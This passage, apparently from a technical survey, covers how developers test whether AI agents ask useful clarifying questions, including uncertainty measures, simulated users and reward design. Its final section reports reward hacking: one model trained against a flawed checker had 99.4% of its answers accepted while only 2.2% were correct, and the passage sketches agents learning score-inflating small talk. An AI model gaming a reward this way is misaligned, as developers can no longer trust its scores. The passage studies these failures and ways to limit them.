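Whether a question is necessary depends on the agent as well as the task. *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples* (Toles, Huang and Yu, 2025) gives the example of a task that states Napoleon's height as 167 cm and asks whether he or Shaquille O'Neal was taller. The task omits O'Neal's height, which seems essential, but a model that knows he was a very tall basketball player can answer without asking for it.

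Toles and colleagues tested how often this kind of thing happens. They took trivia questions that come with lists of supporting facts, deleted one fact from each, and had a small model answer with and without various facts that it might receive in reply to a clarifying question. They measured the benefit of a reply as

$$\Delta r = R(x + f) - R(x)$$

where $x$ is the question with its remaining facts, $f$ is the fact in the reply, and $R$ is the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Only about 28% of the altered questions were "improvable", meaning that at least one possible reply raised the score. In the others the model might have memorised the deleted fact, found the same information in another fact, or reached the right answer through a lucky association. Some would also have stayed wrong whatever the reply. The researchers had deliberately chosen a small model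 that was less likely to have memorised the facts, so a larger one might need even fewer of them.

A developer who deletes information from tasks and rewards the agent for asking about it could therefore reward many useless questions. A necessity check detects this only for the models tested, so the developer has to repeat it for new models and from time to time during training.

### Stopping the agent early

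If an agent can finish by giving an answer, making it answer immediately is a less compute-intensive way to see what it could have done without its next question. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does this with simulated conversations between doctors and patients. After every exchange, a separate model attempts a diagnosis, and the researchers record how often it is right. This shows how much each extra exchange contributes, but not what the doctor could have learned by asking something else.

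Liu, Qu and colleagues then look for an exchange that raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and replace it with another question and answer after which the success rate is below 30%. This gives two conversations that are identical except for the last exchange. The agent should stop asking after the original exchange and continue after the replacement. They used such pairs to train a 3-billion-parameter model to decide when to stop. Its accuracy on new pairs rose from 57% to 85%, but only to 66% if it also learned to write out its reasoning.

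The pairs matter because a model can learn a misleading shortcut from ordinary examples. When the researchers trained the same model on randomly chosen conversations, it became more likely to stop as a conversation got longer, regardless of what the patient had said. When they trained it on the pairs, its likelihood of stopping rose sharply at the exchanges that supplied the decisive information. The method helps little when evidence builds up gradually, because it needs one exchange that makes a large difference.

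### Answering again without the result

Researchers who train search agents have a similar test for unnecessary searches. *Search Wisely* (2025) defines over-search as looking up something the agent already knows, and under-search as failing to look up something it doesn't. Its training method rewards confident search decisions that lead to correct answers. With a 3-billion-parameter model, this reduced over-searches by 1.21% and under-searches by 7.33%.

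*HiPRAG* (2025) describes earlier checks that removed the search result from the agent's context, told the agent to rely on its own knowledge, and had it answer again. This takes a lot of compute when the search comes at the end of a long rollout. HiPRAG instead gives the agent its own search query as a separate question. If the agent's answer matches the conclusion it drew after searching, HiPRAG labels the search redundant.

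The equivalent test with a user would have the agent predict the reply before seeing it. The agent would need the conversation up to that point, because "Which day would you like to leave?" means nothing on its own. The test would label the Boston question redundant whenever the agent predicted "Monday" and the user confirmed it, which again penalises a sensible check because the user gave the most likely answer. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* makes a related objection to HiPRAG's test. An agent can reach the right conclusion from weak evidence, and a search can make that conclusion more reliable without changing it.

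Having the agent predict the reply many times, rather than once, shows the developer how uncertain it was. If it predicts Monday in 16 of 20 attempts and another day in the rest, its first guess may have been right, but it had reason to ask.

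## Does the agent ask more when it is more uncertain?

To tell whether an agent usually asks when it is uncertain and goes ahead when it is confident, a developer has to compare when it asks with how uncertain it is over many tasks, because a single booking can't show the pattern. This comparison tests the agent's policy, its general way of choosing between asking and acting, but can't show whether any one question was worthwhile.

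The developer measures the agent's uncertainty on each task separately from its decision to ask, for example by disabling questions and recording how often it fails. The agent then attempts the same tasks with questions allowed. The developer groups the tasks by uncertainty and plots the share of tasks in each group on which the agent asked. The measurements have to be separate because if the agent is instructed to ask whenever it states an uncertainty above 0.5, its asking will track its stated uncertainty even if the stated numbers are meaningless.

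The table shows two imaginary agents that both ask on 30 of 100 tasks.

| Unaided failure rate | Tasks | Agent A asks on | Agent B asks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 12 | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 6 |
| 80% | 30 | 9 | 22 |

Agent A's asking rate is 30% in every bin, while agent B's rises from 5% to 73%. Without questions, each agent would fail on about 35 tasks. If asking always leads to success, and the agents choose which tasks to ask about at random within each bin, agent A still fails on 24.5 tasks on average and agent B on 15.5.

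AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) reduces the plot to one number. Here, it is the probability that the agent was more uncertain on a randomly chosen task where it asked than on a randomly chosen task where it didn't, counting ties as half. Agent A scores 0.50, which is chance, and agent B scores 0.85.

AUROC doesn't show whether the agent asks often enough. An agent that asks on only five tasks, all in the 80% bin, scores 0.87 and still fails on 31 tasks. The developer therefore also needs the asking rates.

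### Asking rates on ambiguous and clear questions

The selectivity gap is simpler because it uses the dataset's labels instead of a measure of uncertainty. Training raised the gap on PACIFIC from −8 to +61 points. Li and colleagues also trained versions of the model on PACIFIC without parts of the reward, and the results help explain the increase. ReAct is a prompt format in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

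| Agent | Asks on ambiguous questions | Asks on clear questions | Selectivity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 7B with ReAct prompt | 32.9% | 41.0% | −8.1 |
| CIGAsk 3B | 53.9% | 17.9% | +36.0 |
| CIGAsk 7B | 87.3% | 26.0% | +61.3 |
| CIGAsk 7B without the information-gain score | 76.3% | 16.7% | +59.6 |
| CIGAsk 7B without the ambiguity bonus | 17.1% | 3.6% | +13.5 |
| CIGAsk 7B without either | 8.7% | 3.5% | +5.2 |

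The ambiguity bonus accounts for most of the gap. The bonus and the gap are both based on the same kind of label, so the result shows that the model learned to recognise what annotators call ambiguous. Testing whether it asks when it would otherwise fail would require measuring how often it fails on each question without help.

An agent can also show a large gap and still ask many unnecessary questions. If 16% of the test questions are ambiguous, as in the full dataset, about six in ten of the test questions on which the trained 7B model asks for clarification are already clear. For the untrained model, nearly nine in ten are.

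### Four ways to measure uncertainty

The **unaided failure rate** is the most direct measure of what the developer cares about, but it requires several complete attempts at each task. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average correctness of a group of rollouts is an unbiased estimate of the model's chance of success, with variance inversely proportional to the number of rollouts. With eight attempts and a true failure rate of 30%, the standard error is still 16 percentage points.

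The failure rate can also mislead when each task has one fixed simulated user. Suppose 100 users ask for "the usual flight to Boston", and 80 of them want the Monday flight. An agent that books Monday without asking never fails those 80 and always fails the other 20. Sorting tasks by failure rate then puts identical requests in opposite bins, even though the agent can't tell them apart before asking. The developer can avoid this by pairing each request with several hidden goals and averaging the results, which gives all 100 tasks a failure rate of 20%.

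**Disagreement among sampled answers.** The developer samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups, known as semantic entropy:

$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) collect answers from several models and treat a request as a candidate for clarification when the entropy of those answers is at least 0.45. If four of five answers agree and one differs, the entropy is 0.50 (using natural logarithms), which is above the threshold.

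This doesn't require a correct answer, but it multiplies the amount of text the models must generate. Yang and colleagues also say that models may give different answers to a request they could reasonably answer without asking, or agree on an answer to a request that lacks something essential. In the Boston example, the samples might all choose Monday even though a fifth of users want another flight. Yang and colleagues therefore have another model judge whether the request is complete, and a further model settle any conflict. They do this only while building training data, so the model trained on that data can decide in a single pass.

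In programming, asking the user a question when sampled programs behave differently seems to produce too many questions. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that an earlier method of this kind asks many unnecessary questions, while methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary ones. Two programs may behave differently only because one has a bug, which the user can't fix by answering a question.

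A common measure of uncertainty multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to each token of its answer. The model calculates these while writing, so the measure takes almost no extra computation if the developer can access them. But a low result can reflect variety in wording as well as doubt about what to do. If an agent is certain which flight to book but equally likely to begin with "Booking now" or "I'll book that", the probability of its message is at most 0.5. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid such probabilities in their method because they are often sensitive to typos and the length of the text.

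**Stated uncertainty.** The agent can state its confidence as a number, which takes a few extra tokens and works with any model, but the number is often too high. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) compared the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with its success rate on five benchmarks, using three prompting methods. The confidence was too high every time, and the average difference ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. Stated confidence may still be useful for ranking tasks, but a developer can't read 0.9 as a 90% chance of success.

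### Doubt about the request and difficulty of the task

An agent can be uncertain because the request leaves something out or because the task is hard. A user can supply a missing travel date but usually can't help an agent that struggles with a badly designed booking site. All four measures can combine these two kinds of uncertainty, so an agent that asks more as its measured uncertainty rises may still ask many questions that can't help.

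The same confusion makes a low asking rate hard to judge. Li and colleagues tested their PACIFIC-trained model on two sets of general-knowledge questions it hadn't trained on. It asked on 5.6% of TriviaQA questions and 9.4% of NQ Open questions. When it had to answer NQ Open questions directly, its word-overlap score was only 25.9 out of 100. If it failed because it didn't know the facts, not asking was sensible. But AmbigNQ, a set of mostly ambiguous questions, was drawn from NQ Open, so the model may also have missed many chances to ask.

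Matsnev tested whether agents ask more selectively when they report their uncertainty about the request separately from their uncertainty about the action. Before choosing an action, the agent rates how much the request leaves open. A rating of 0 means the request has only one correct interpretation, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent then states its confidence in the action. Its instructions require it to ask if the first rating is at least 0.5.

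Matsnev used five models and ran each method on 100 tasks per benchmark, half of them made underspecified by removing details from the request. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the removed details were words such as "black" or "leather". In ALFWorld, they were the object or the destination, as in "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asked on one of these tasks received the original request. The two comparison methods had the agent state only its confidence in the action, and one of them kept the agent's earlier statements in its context.

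The table gives averages over the five models. F1 combines precision and recall as Ask-F1 does, but counts whole tasks instead of individual questions. The selectivity gaps follow from the precision, recall and accuracy that Matsnev gives for each model.

| Method | ALFWorld F1 | ALFWorld gap (points) | WebShop F1 | WebShop gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence number | 0.39 | +17 | 0.18 | −35 |
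| One number, kept in context | 0.50 | +25 | 0.21 | −42 |
| Separate request uncertainty | 0.68 | +36 | 0.46 | −4 |
| Always asking | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

Separating the two raised F1 on ALFWorld by 73% compared with using one confidence number, and by 36% compared with an agent that also remembered its earlier confidence. But F1 makes the results look better than they are. Half of the tasks are underspecified, so an agent that always asks scores about 0.67, almost as high as the best method on ALFWorld and far higher than any method on WebShop.

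The selectivity gap also differs widely between models on WebShop. With the separate ratings, GLM-4.7 asked on 83% of underspecified tasks and about 39% of complete ones. GPT-5.1 asked on 11% and about 26%, and GPT-OSS-120B on 26% and about 84%, so both asked more often when nothing was missing. This might be because complete requests can be harder to satisfy. The shop may have no shirt in the requested colour and size, but almost any shirt will do if the request leaves those details out. An agent that asks when it can't find a match would then ask more often about complete requests.

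The extra ratings may also distract the agent from its task. Averaged over all five models and five benchmarks, the success rate was 28.6% with one confidence number and 27.0% with separate ratings, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. GPT-5.1's drop from 32.1% to 19.2% on REAL, a set of simulated websites, is less likely to be due to chance. In some of the failures, Matsnev found that the agent discussed at length whether the request was complete, then justified its action only briefly.

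### More reasoning can mean fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that an agent asked fewer clarifying questions when it reasoned more, the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning helped it notice what it didn't know. They ran a ReAct agent based on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort on CondAmbigQA, a dataset in which every question is ambiguous. Above the "low" setting, the agent asked very few clarifying questions. They report similar trends for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, with differences between models. Claude Haiku asked little at any setting and practically stopped asking when the user could correct its answer.

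Fewer questions would be a good sign if reasoning had made them unnecessary. That may be true of Gemini, whose long answers cover several meanings at once. With GPT-5.4-mini, though, the ReAct agent's scores improved only slightly and inconsistently as reasoning increased. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra tokens to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether to ask. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to measure the failure rate at each effort level when the agent cannot ask questions, and include unambiguous questions in the test set so that a selectivity gap can be measured.

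### When coding agents stop to ask

Data from real use can show how often agents ask, but not how often they would have failed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and the difference grew with task complexity.

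Anthropic reads this as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect its behaviour. Task complexity is also a poor measure of uncertainty about the request, because complex tasks tend to take more steps, which gives an agent more chances to ask even if its chance of asking at each step is constant. By Claude's own classification, 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to get diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12% to request access or credentials, and 11% to get approval.

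Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) give a less favourable picture in *SWE-chat*. They analysed almost 18,000 sessions shared by open-source developers, about 69% of which used Claude Code. Agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted them in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, often by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. Both accounts can be true, because an agent can ask more often than users interrupt it and still ask rarely. The amount of pushback suggests that agents sometimes didn't ask when they should have, but many corrections may have been for mistakes that no question would have prevented.

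### How a good correlation can mislead

The value of a question depends on the stakes as well as the agent's failure rate. Suppose that without asking, an agent would choose the wrong restaurant 40% of the time, with a loss of 0.1 because the user can easily rebook, and the wrong non-refundable flight 10% of the time, with a loss of 1. If asking always prevents the mistake, a question saves 0.04 on average for the restaurant and 0.1 for the flight. With a penalty of 0.05 for asking, the agent should ask only about the flight. An agent that does this makes every decision correctly but has an AUROC of 0, because it asks about the task with the lower failure rate. An agent that asks only about restaurants has an AUROC of 1 and gets every decision wrong. Sorting the tasks by expected loss, which is the failure rate times the loss from a failure, reverses the two scores.

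Combining different kinds of task can also create a trend that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose an agent has learned to ask more often about flights than about hotels but pays no useful attention to its uncertainty.

| Unaided failure rate | Hotels: asked / tasks | Flights: asked / tasks | Combined asking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 / 80 (10%) | 12 / 20 (60%) | 20% |
| 50% | 1 / 20 (5%) | 40 / 80 (50%) | 41% |

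The agent's combined rate of asking doubles as the failure rate rises, even though within hotels and within flights it asks less often about the riskier tasks. The trend appears only because most of the risky tasks are flights. The developer should plot each type of task separately, and doing the same for Anthropic's comparison of simple and complex tasks would improve it.

An uncertainty measure can also appear predictive only because it tracks rollout length. Matsnev tried to predict which attempts would succeed by multiplying together the confidence GPT-5.1 stated at each step. On ALFWorld, this gave an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the prompting method. Replacing the stated confidences with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94, and using one divided by the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99, because failed attempts were longer. Longer attempts also give the agent more chances to ask,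 so a measure that accumulates over the rollout could appear to predict asking for the same reason. Measuring uncertainty at the same early point in every task avoids this problem.

### When training changes the measure

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on 80% of the answers to which it gives an 80% probability. Ma and colleagues measured how GRPO affects calibration by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and testing it on a 2024 mathematics competition. The model's average confidence, based on its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence error, which averages how far confidence exceeds accuracy where confidence is too high, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The variance in confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

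If a developer counts tasks with a confidence below 0.9 as uncertain, that bin would contain many tasks before this training and almost none afterwards, even though the requests are the same. Dividing the tasks into equal-sized groups from least to most confident avoids empty bins, and AUROC doesn't change if confidence rises everywhere without altering the order. But when nearly all the values are close to 0.98, a little noise can change the order.

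Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that GRPO also makes models overconfident when they predict random yes-or-no outcomes. The Boston booking is similar, because the same request comes from users who want different flights. Two other reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and RLOO, produced well-calibrated models, as did GRPO without the step that divides by the group's standard deviation.

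Dividing by the standard deviation can cause overconfidence. Suppose a model correctly assigns a probability of 0.8 to the user wanting Monday, and its penalty is the square of its error. Raising the estimate by 0.01 reduces the penalty by about 0.004 if the user wants Monday and increases it by about 0.016 otherwise. Since the user wants Monday four times in five, these changes average out to zero, and training leaves the estimate at 0.8. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss about the same size, so the more frequent gains outweigh the losses and training pushes the estimate towards 1.

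Developers can train for calibration directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state a confidence with each answer and adds a score that is highest, on average, when the confidence is accurate. This improved calibration, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning harmed it. Ma and colleagues found that the method reduced accuracy on the competition problems compared with GRPO. When they rewarded the answer and the stated confidence separately, Qwen3-8B matched GRPO's accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks, and its average calibration error fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

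The unaided failure rate also changes during training, but a fall in this rate means the agent really needs less help. An agent that asks on 40% of tasks early in training and 20% later may be just as selective if its unaided failure rate has also halved. A developer who still used the early failure rates would wrongly conclude that the agent had started to ask too little. Measuring the failure rates again at each checkpoint prevents this, and a fixed set of labelled tasks can show whether the agent's behaviour has changed.

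## Is a low score the fault of the question, the answer or the agent?

Any test that uses the user's reply scores the agent's question, the reply, and the agent's use of the reply together. A well-chosen question therefore scores about zero if the user can't answer it or the agent ignores the answer. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools on a user's behalf, reports that some agents asked questions too vague for the user to answer helpfully. Others asked several questions at once, lost track of which reply belonged to which question, and misapplied the answers. The developer needs to know which part failed, because a bad question and a misread reply call for different training, and a bad reply may only mean that the user simulator needs fixing.

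### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a user who wants the Tuesday flight asks for "the usual flight to Boston". The agent asks, "Which flight do you usually take?" The simulated user says, "The early one", which describes both the Monday and the Tuesday flight, and the agent books Monday. When the developer reruns the task from that reply, the agent books the right flight in 4 of 20 attempts. (All the results in this example are invented.)

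Three tests show that the fault lies with the reply. First, the developer replaces the reply with a correct one, "The Tuesday one", and the same agent now succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts. The question was therefore good enough to get the missing fact, and the agent can use a clear answer. Next, the developer gives the original reply, "The early one", to a different model that isn't being trained. It succeeds in only 5 of 20 attempts, so the reply didn't help that model either. Finally, the developer restarts the task and changes the request to "Book the Tuesday flight to Boston." The agent succeeds in 19 of 20 attempts, so it can make the booking.

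The results would be different if the agent or the question were at fault. If the user had said "Tuesday" and the agent had booked Monday anyway, the other model would have succeeded with the same reply. If the agent had asked whether the trip was for work, even a correct reply wouldn't have helped.

| Correct reply, same agent | Original reply, other model | Fact in the request, same agent | Most likely fault |
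|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | The reply |
| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | The agent's use of replies |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | The question |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | The wording of the reply, which only the other model understood |
| Fails | Succeeds | Fails | The agent's ability to do the task |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The task, which is too hard or lacks something else |

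If the agent succeeds when a correct reply gives it a fact but fails when the request already contains that fact, it may be losing track of details it read early on.

The correct reply must answer the question the agent asked. If the developer answers "Is the trip for work?" with "Tuesday", a pointless question passes the check. The other model must also attempt the task without any reply, because it might have guessed Tuesday by itself. The pattern in the third row can arise when the reply was useless and the agent also ignores good replies. Giving the other model the correct reply settles this, because that model will still fail if the question was at fault. With 20 attempts per check, the standard error can reach 11 percentage points, so only large differences are informative for a single question.

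Li and colleagues already do something close to the check with another model. They have a frozen model score the correct answer with and without the reply. If the reply raises the score a lot and the agent still fails, the reply was probably useful, and the agent either didn't use it or made a different mistake.

Putting the fact in the request also shows how much any question could achieve. The Qwen3-8B customer-service agent completed only 18% of its tasks even when the user told it everything at the start, so it had little to gain from better questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues went further and gave Llama-3.1-8B the correct answer to put in its own words. It scored 0.619, compared with 0.495 when it answered without asking. When the user couldn't correct its answer, REVOIR's best score with that model was 0.553. That is almost half of the way from 0.495 to 0.619, although it looks poor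 out of 1.

### What users can realistically answer

The most direct evidence on whether users can answer comes from CLARITI, a model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained to ask questions about software bugs. They took 112 bug reports that experts had marked as badly underspecified and sorted the missing information into six categories, such as error messages, steps to reproduce the bug and software versions. GPT-5 then rewrote 500 other reports, leaving out some of these categories. In each test, a model reads the shortened report and asks all its questions at once, a simulated user answers from the full report, and a separate coding agent attempts the fix. The coding agent is always the same, so differences in success come from the questions and answers.

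A question counts as answerable if the full report contains the information it asks for and the shortened one doesn't. A typical answerable question is "Share the stack trace", which asks for the program's record of where it failed. "What is the middleware execution order?" is typically unanswerable, because it concerns internal workings that users rarely see. The table gives results for 250 bugs.

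| Who asks | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| CLARITI, no reward for answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI, no reward for relevance | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| Nobody, but the agent gets the full report | 41.6% | 0 | |

CLARITI fixed only three more bugs than GPT-5, but it asked 41% fewer questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues point out that it reached 88% of the success rate achieved with the full report, but that figure includes bugs the agent could fix without any answers. Shortening the reports lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, and CLARITI's questions recovered about three quarters of that loss.

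For both CLARITI and GPT-5, nearly two thirds of the questions had no answer in the full report, leaving roughly 1.1 answerable questions per bug for CLARITI and 1.9 for GPT-5. GPT-5 got more answers but didn't fix more bugs, probably because it asked about less useful topics. About 26% of CLARITI's questions concerned error messages, the most valuable category, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. In one case, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions and CLARITI asked none.

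Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude from weak evidence that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent by cluttering its context. Removing the reward for answerability cut the success rate by 12 points, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano fixed 29.6% of the bugs with the same share. The agent also did slightly better with these questions than with none. Their claim that the information most often missing isn't the most valuable is doubtful too, because the paper's text and table differ on what is missing most often. According to the table, it is error information, which is also the most valuable.

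The full report only approximates what a user knows. A real developer could run a command and describe the result even if the report didn't mention it, while someone who has just run into the bug might know much less than the report contains.

### How much the simulated user matters

Kong and colleagues trained their InfoPO agent with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user, then tested the same agent with other simulated users. On τ²-Bench, its average score was 0.173 with the original user, 0.203 when GPT-4o-mini had stricter instructions, and 0.215 with GPT-4.1. The gain of 0.04 from switching to GPT-4.1 is about four times InfoPO's average lead over the best rival training method on that benchmark. Users in τ²-Bench also have to operate software, so their mistakes can make a task fail even when the agent asks good questions. The programming score rose less, from 0.480 to 0.502 with GPT-4.1.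 On UserGym the scores hardly differed, perhaps because a stronger model is also better at following instructions to reveal information slowly and resist persuasion.

Li and colleagues tested whether CIGAsk needs GPT-4o as its simulated user by replacing it with two small open models.

| Simulated user | Score on PACIFIC | Score when the agent asked | Asks on ambiguous questions | Selectivity gap (points) |
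|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | +61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.783 | 0.752 | 86% | +64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.677 | 0.536 | 46% | +33 |

The 7B model was almost as good as GPT-4o, but the 3B model was much worse. Li and colleagues read the replies in eight ambiguous cases. The 7B model's replies matched what the user meant in all eight, and the 3B model's in only one. In one case, the agent asked a good question, which expense the user meant, but the 3B model replied "Research and development" although its instructions specified selling, general and administrative expenses. Wrong answers during the test could explain the lower scores. They can't explain why the agent asked about ambiguous questions half as often, because it decides whether to ask before it gets a reply. It seems to have learned from bad replies during training that asking wasn't worthwhile.

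REVOIR isn't trained, so it can't learn from bad replies to stop asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it with an inattentive user who answered 20% of questions with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess." With two Llama models, REVOIR still scored higher than the other methods when its answer ended the conversation. With Llama-3.1-8B, they raised the share of dismissive replies as high as 90%, and the scores of REVOIR and its information-gain version barely fell, while the ReAct agents got worse. This is only partly reassuring, because if the score barely falls when 90% of replies are useless, either the agent keeps asking until it gets a real answer or the answers weren't adding much.

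They also compared their simulated user with people. Annotators read 89 conversations, judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them, and agreed with the simulator on 72. Most disagreements were over answers the simulator had rejected. People agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections, so it probably asks for more corrections than a person would. The comparison didn't cover replies to clarifying questions, which the tests in this field depend on.

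### Do real people answer the same way?

A simulator can be accurate without being realistic. *AppWorld-UL* reports a check of 312 simulated replies that found only four wrong. But the check compared the replies with what a person with the simulator's information would say, and real users often know less. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites research in which simulated searchers and pupils had a "curse of knowledge", meaning that they knew too much to be realistic.

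Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of the people's. A simulated customer might open with a full name, email address and order number, where a person would just ask for help with a return. Customers who volunteer everything leave the agent with less to ask about but are unusually helpful when it does ask, so they can bias a test of questions in either direction.

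Making simulators more realistic is hard. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Simulators can also make tasks harder. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for τ-bench's retail tasks. The agent succeeded more often with simulated users than with these participants on moderately difficult tasks, but less often on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user moved the success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

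*LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Its agent answered questions by contacting simulated people who had the relevant documents. When a real person took over one of these roles in 100 test cases, that person's replies were slightly longer than the simulator's, and the agent's answers were slightly better.

The best evidence so far that an agent trained on simulated users can ask real people better questions comes from Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026). In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, they removed details from long image descriptions and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them by questioning simulated users of varying patience. They then tested the agent with 76 people in 456 sessions. People using the trained model matched a reference image significantly better than those using the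 untrained one, while answering significantly fewer questions and spending less time. But in both this study and the one with documents, participants had something to consult when answering, which someone trying to remember a booking or explain a bug may not have.

### What a perfect user does to training

In the original Boston example, booking without asking succeeds 80% of the time, and asking has a net value of 0.15 if every user can answer. If many users are instead assistants booking for a manager, and only 40% of all users know which flight is wanted, the gain from asking falls from 0.2 to 0.08, and its net value to 0.03. If one user in twenty also gives up when asked, the expected reward from asking is 0.95 × 0.88 − 0.05, or about 0.79, which is less than the 0.8 from booking without asking. An agent trained with users who always know the answer and cooperate would still learn to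 ask.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) explains that a standard τ-bench user ends the conversation only when it has achieved its goal, so an agent can't lose a customer by asking too much.

Developers can make training more realistic by including simulated users who don't know the answer, don't pay attention or leave, preferably at rates measured in real conversations. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes one way to compare simulated users with real ones. A language model lists the important pieces of information in each conversation and identifies whether the user or the agent supplied each one. The developer then compares the odds that a piece came from the user in simulated and real conversations. If simulated users supply 60% of the information and real users 40%, the odds ratio is (0.6/0.4)/(0.4/0.6) = 2.25, which means the simulated users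 supply too much.

If a question gets a bad reply from the simulator and real users usually couldn't answer it either, it deserves its low score, however useful the missing fact would have been. If the reply was bad because it contradicted the simulator's instructions, as happened with the 3B model, the developer should correct the reply or discard the rollout. Otherwise the agent learns to stop asking a question that real users could answer.

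## What happens when the test result is used as the reward?

A developer can log a test's scores to look at later, or add them to the reward. Logging has no effect on the agent, but rewarding a score makes any behaviour that raises it more common, including behaviour the developer did not intend.

Suppose that early in training, 90% of the questions with a high InfoPO score ask for a missing detail, and the other 10% are small talk that only changes the wording of the agent's next message. The score is a decent guide to which questions helped. If the developer starts rewarding it, training reinforces both kinds of question. Small talk may spread faster because it works in any conversation, while asking for a missing detail requires the agent to work out what is missing. If it does, a high score becomes weaker evidence that a question was useful, even though the formula hasn't changed.

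*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) measured a severe case of this in a model trained with GRPO to satisfy an imperfect answer checker. Over 20 rounds of training, the share of its answers that the checker accepted on test problems rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same thing happened in all five runs. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong at the start, so training had many wrong answers to reinforce. Using separate test problems did not help, because the checker accepted wrong answers on those too.

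A more basic flaw in rewarding influence alone is that harmful changes earn as much as helpful ones. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) describes a system in which one model alters the evidence about a patient and another model answers again. An early version rewarded the first model equally for any change in the answer, and the harmful changes cancelled out the accuracy gained from corrections.

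### How InfoPO limits its information reward

InfoPO also rewards influence, by measuring how much a reply raised the probability of the agent's next action. But Kong and colleagues combine this score with the task reward, and a gate controls the balance between them. The advantage of each token is

$$A = A_{\text{task}} + \beta\, g\, A_{\text{info}}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1+e^{\sigma/T}}$$

$A_{\text{task}}$ and $A_{\text{info}}$ are the standardised task reward and information score, $\beta$ sets the overall strength of the information score, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the task rewards in the rollout group. $T$ sets how sharply the gate $g$ responds to $\sigma$. When all the rollouts earn the same task reward, $\sigma$ is zero and $g$ is 0.5, its highest value. As the rewards spread out, $g$ falls and the information score counts for less relative to the task reward.

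On UserGym, $\beta$ and $T$ are both 0.5. If two of five attempts earn a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0, the gate lowers the weight on the information score from 0.25 to 0.14. On τ²-Bench, where $T$ is 0.05, the same split lowers the weight almost to zero.

Kong and colleagues also trained an agent with a fixed weight instead of the gate, and examined the 10% of turns with the highest information scores.

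| | With gate | Without gate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a specific detail, share of top-scoring turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic open questions, share of top-scoring turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average score of specific questions | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average score of generic questions | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Correlation between response length and score | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Turns per episode | 10.4 | 13.5 |

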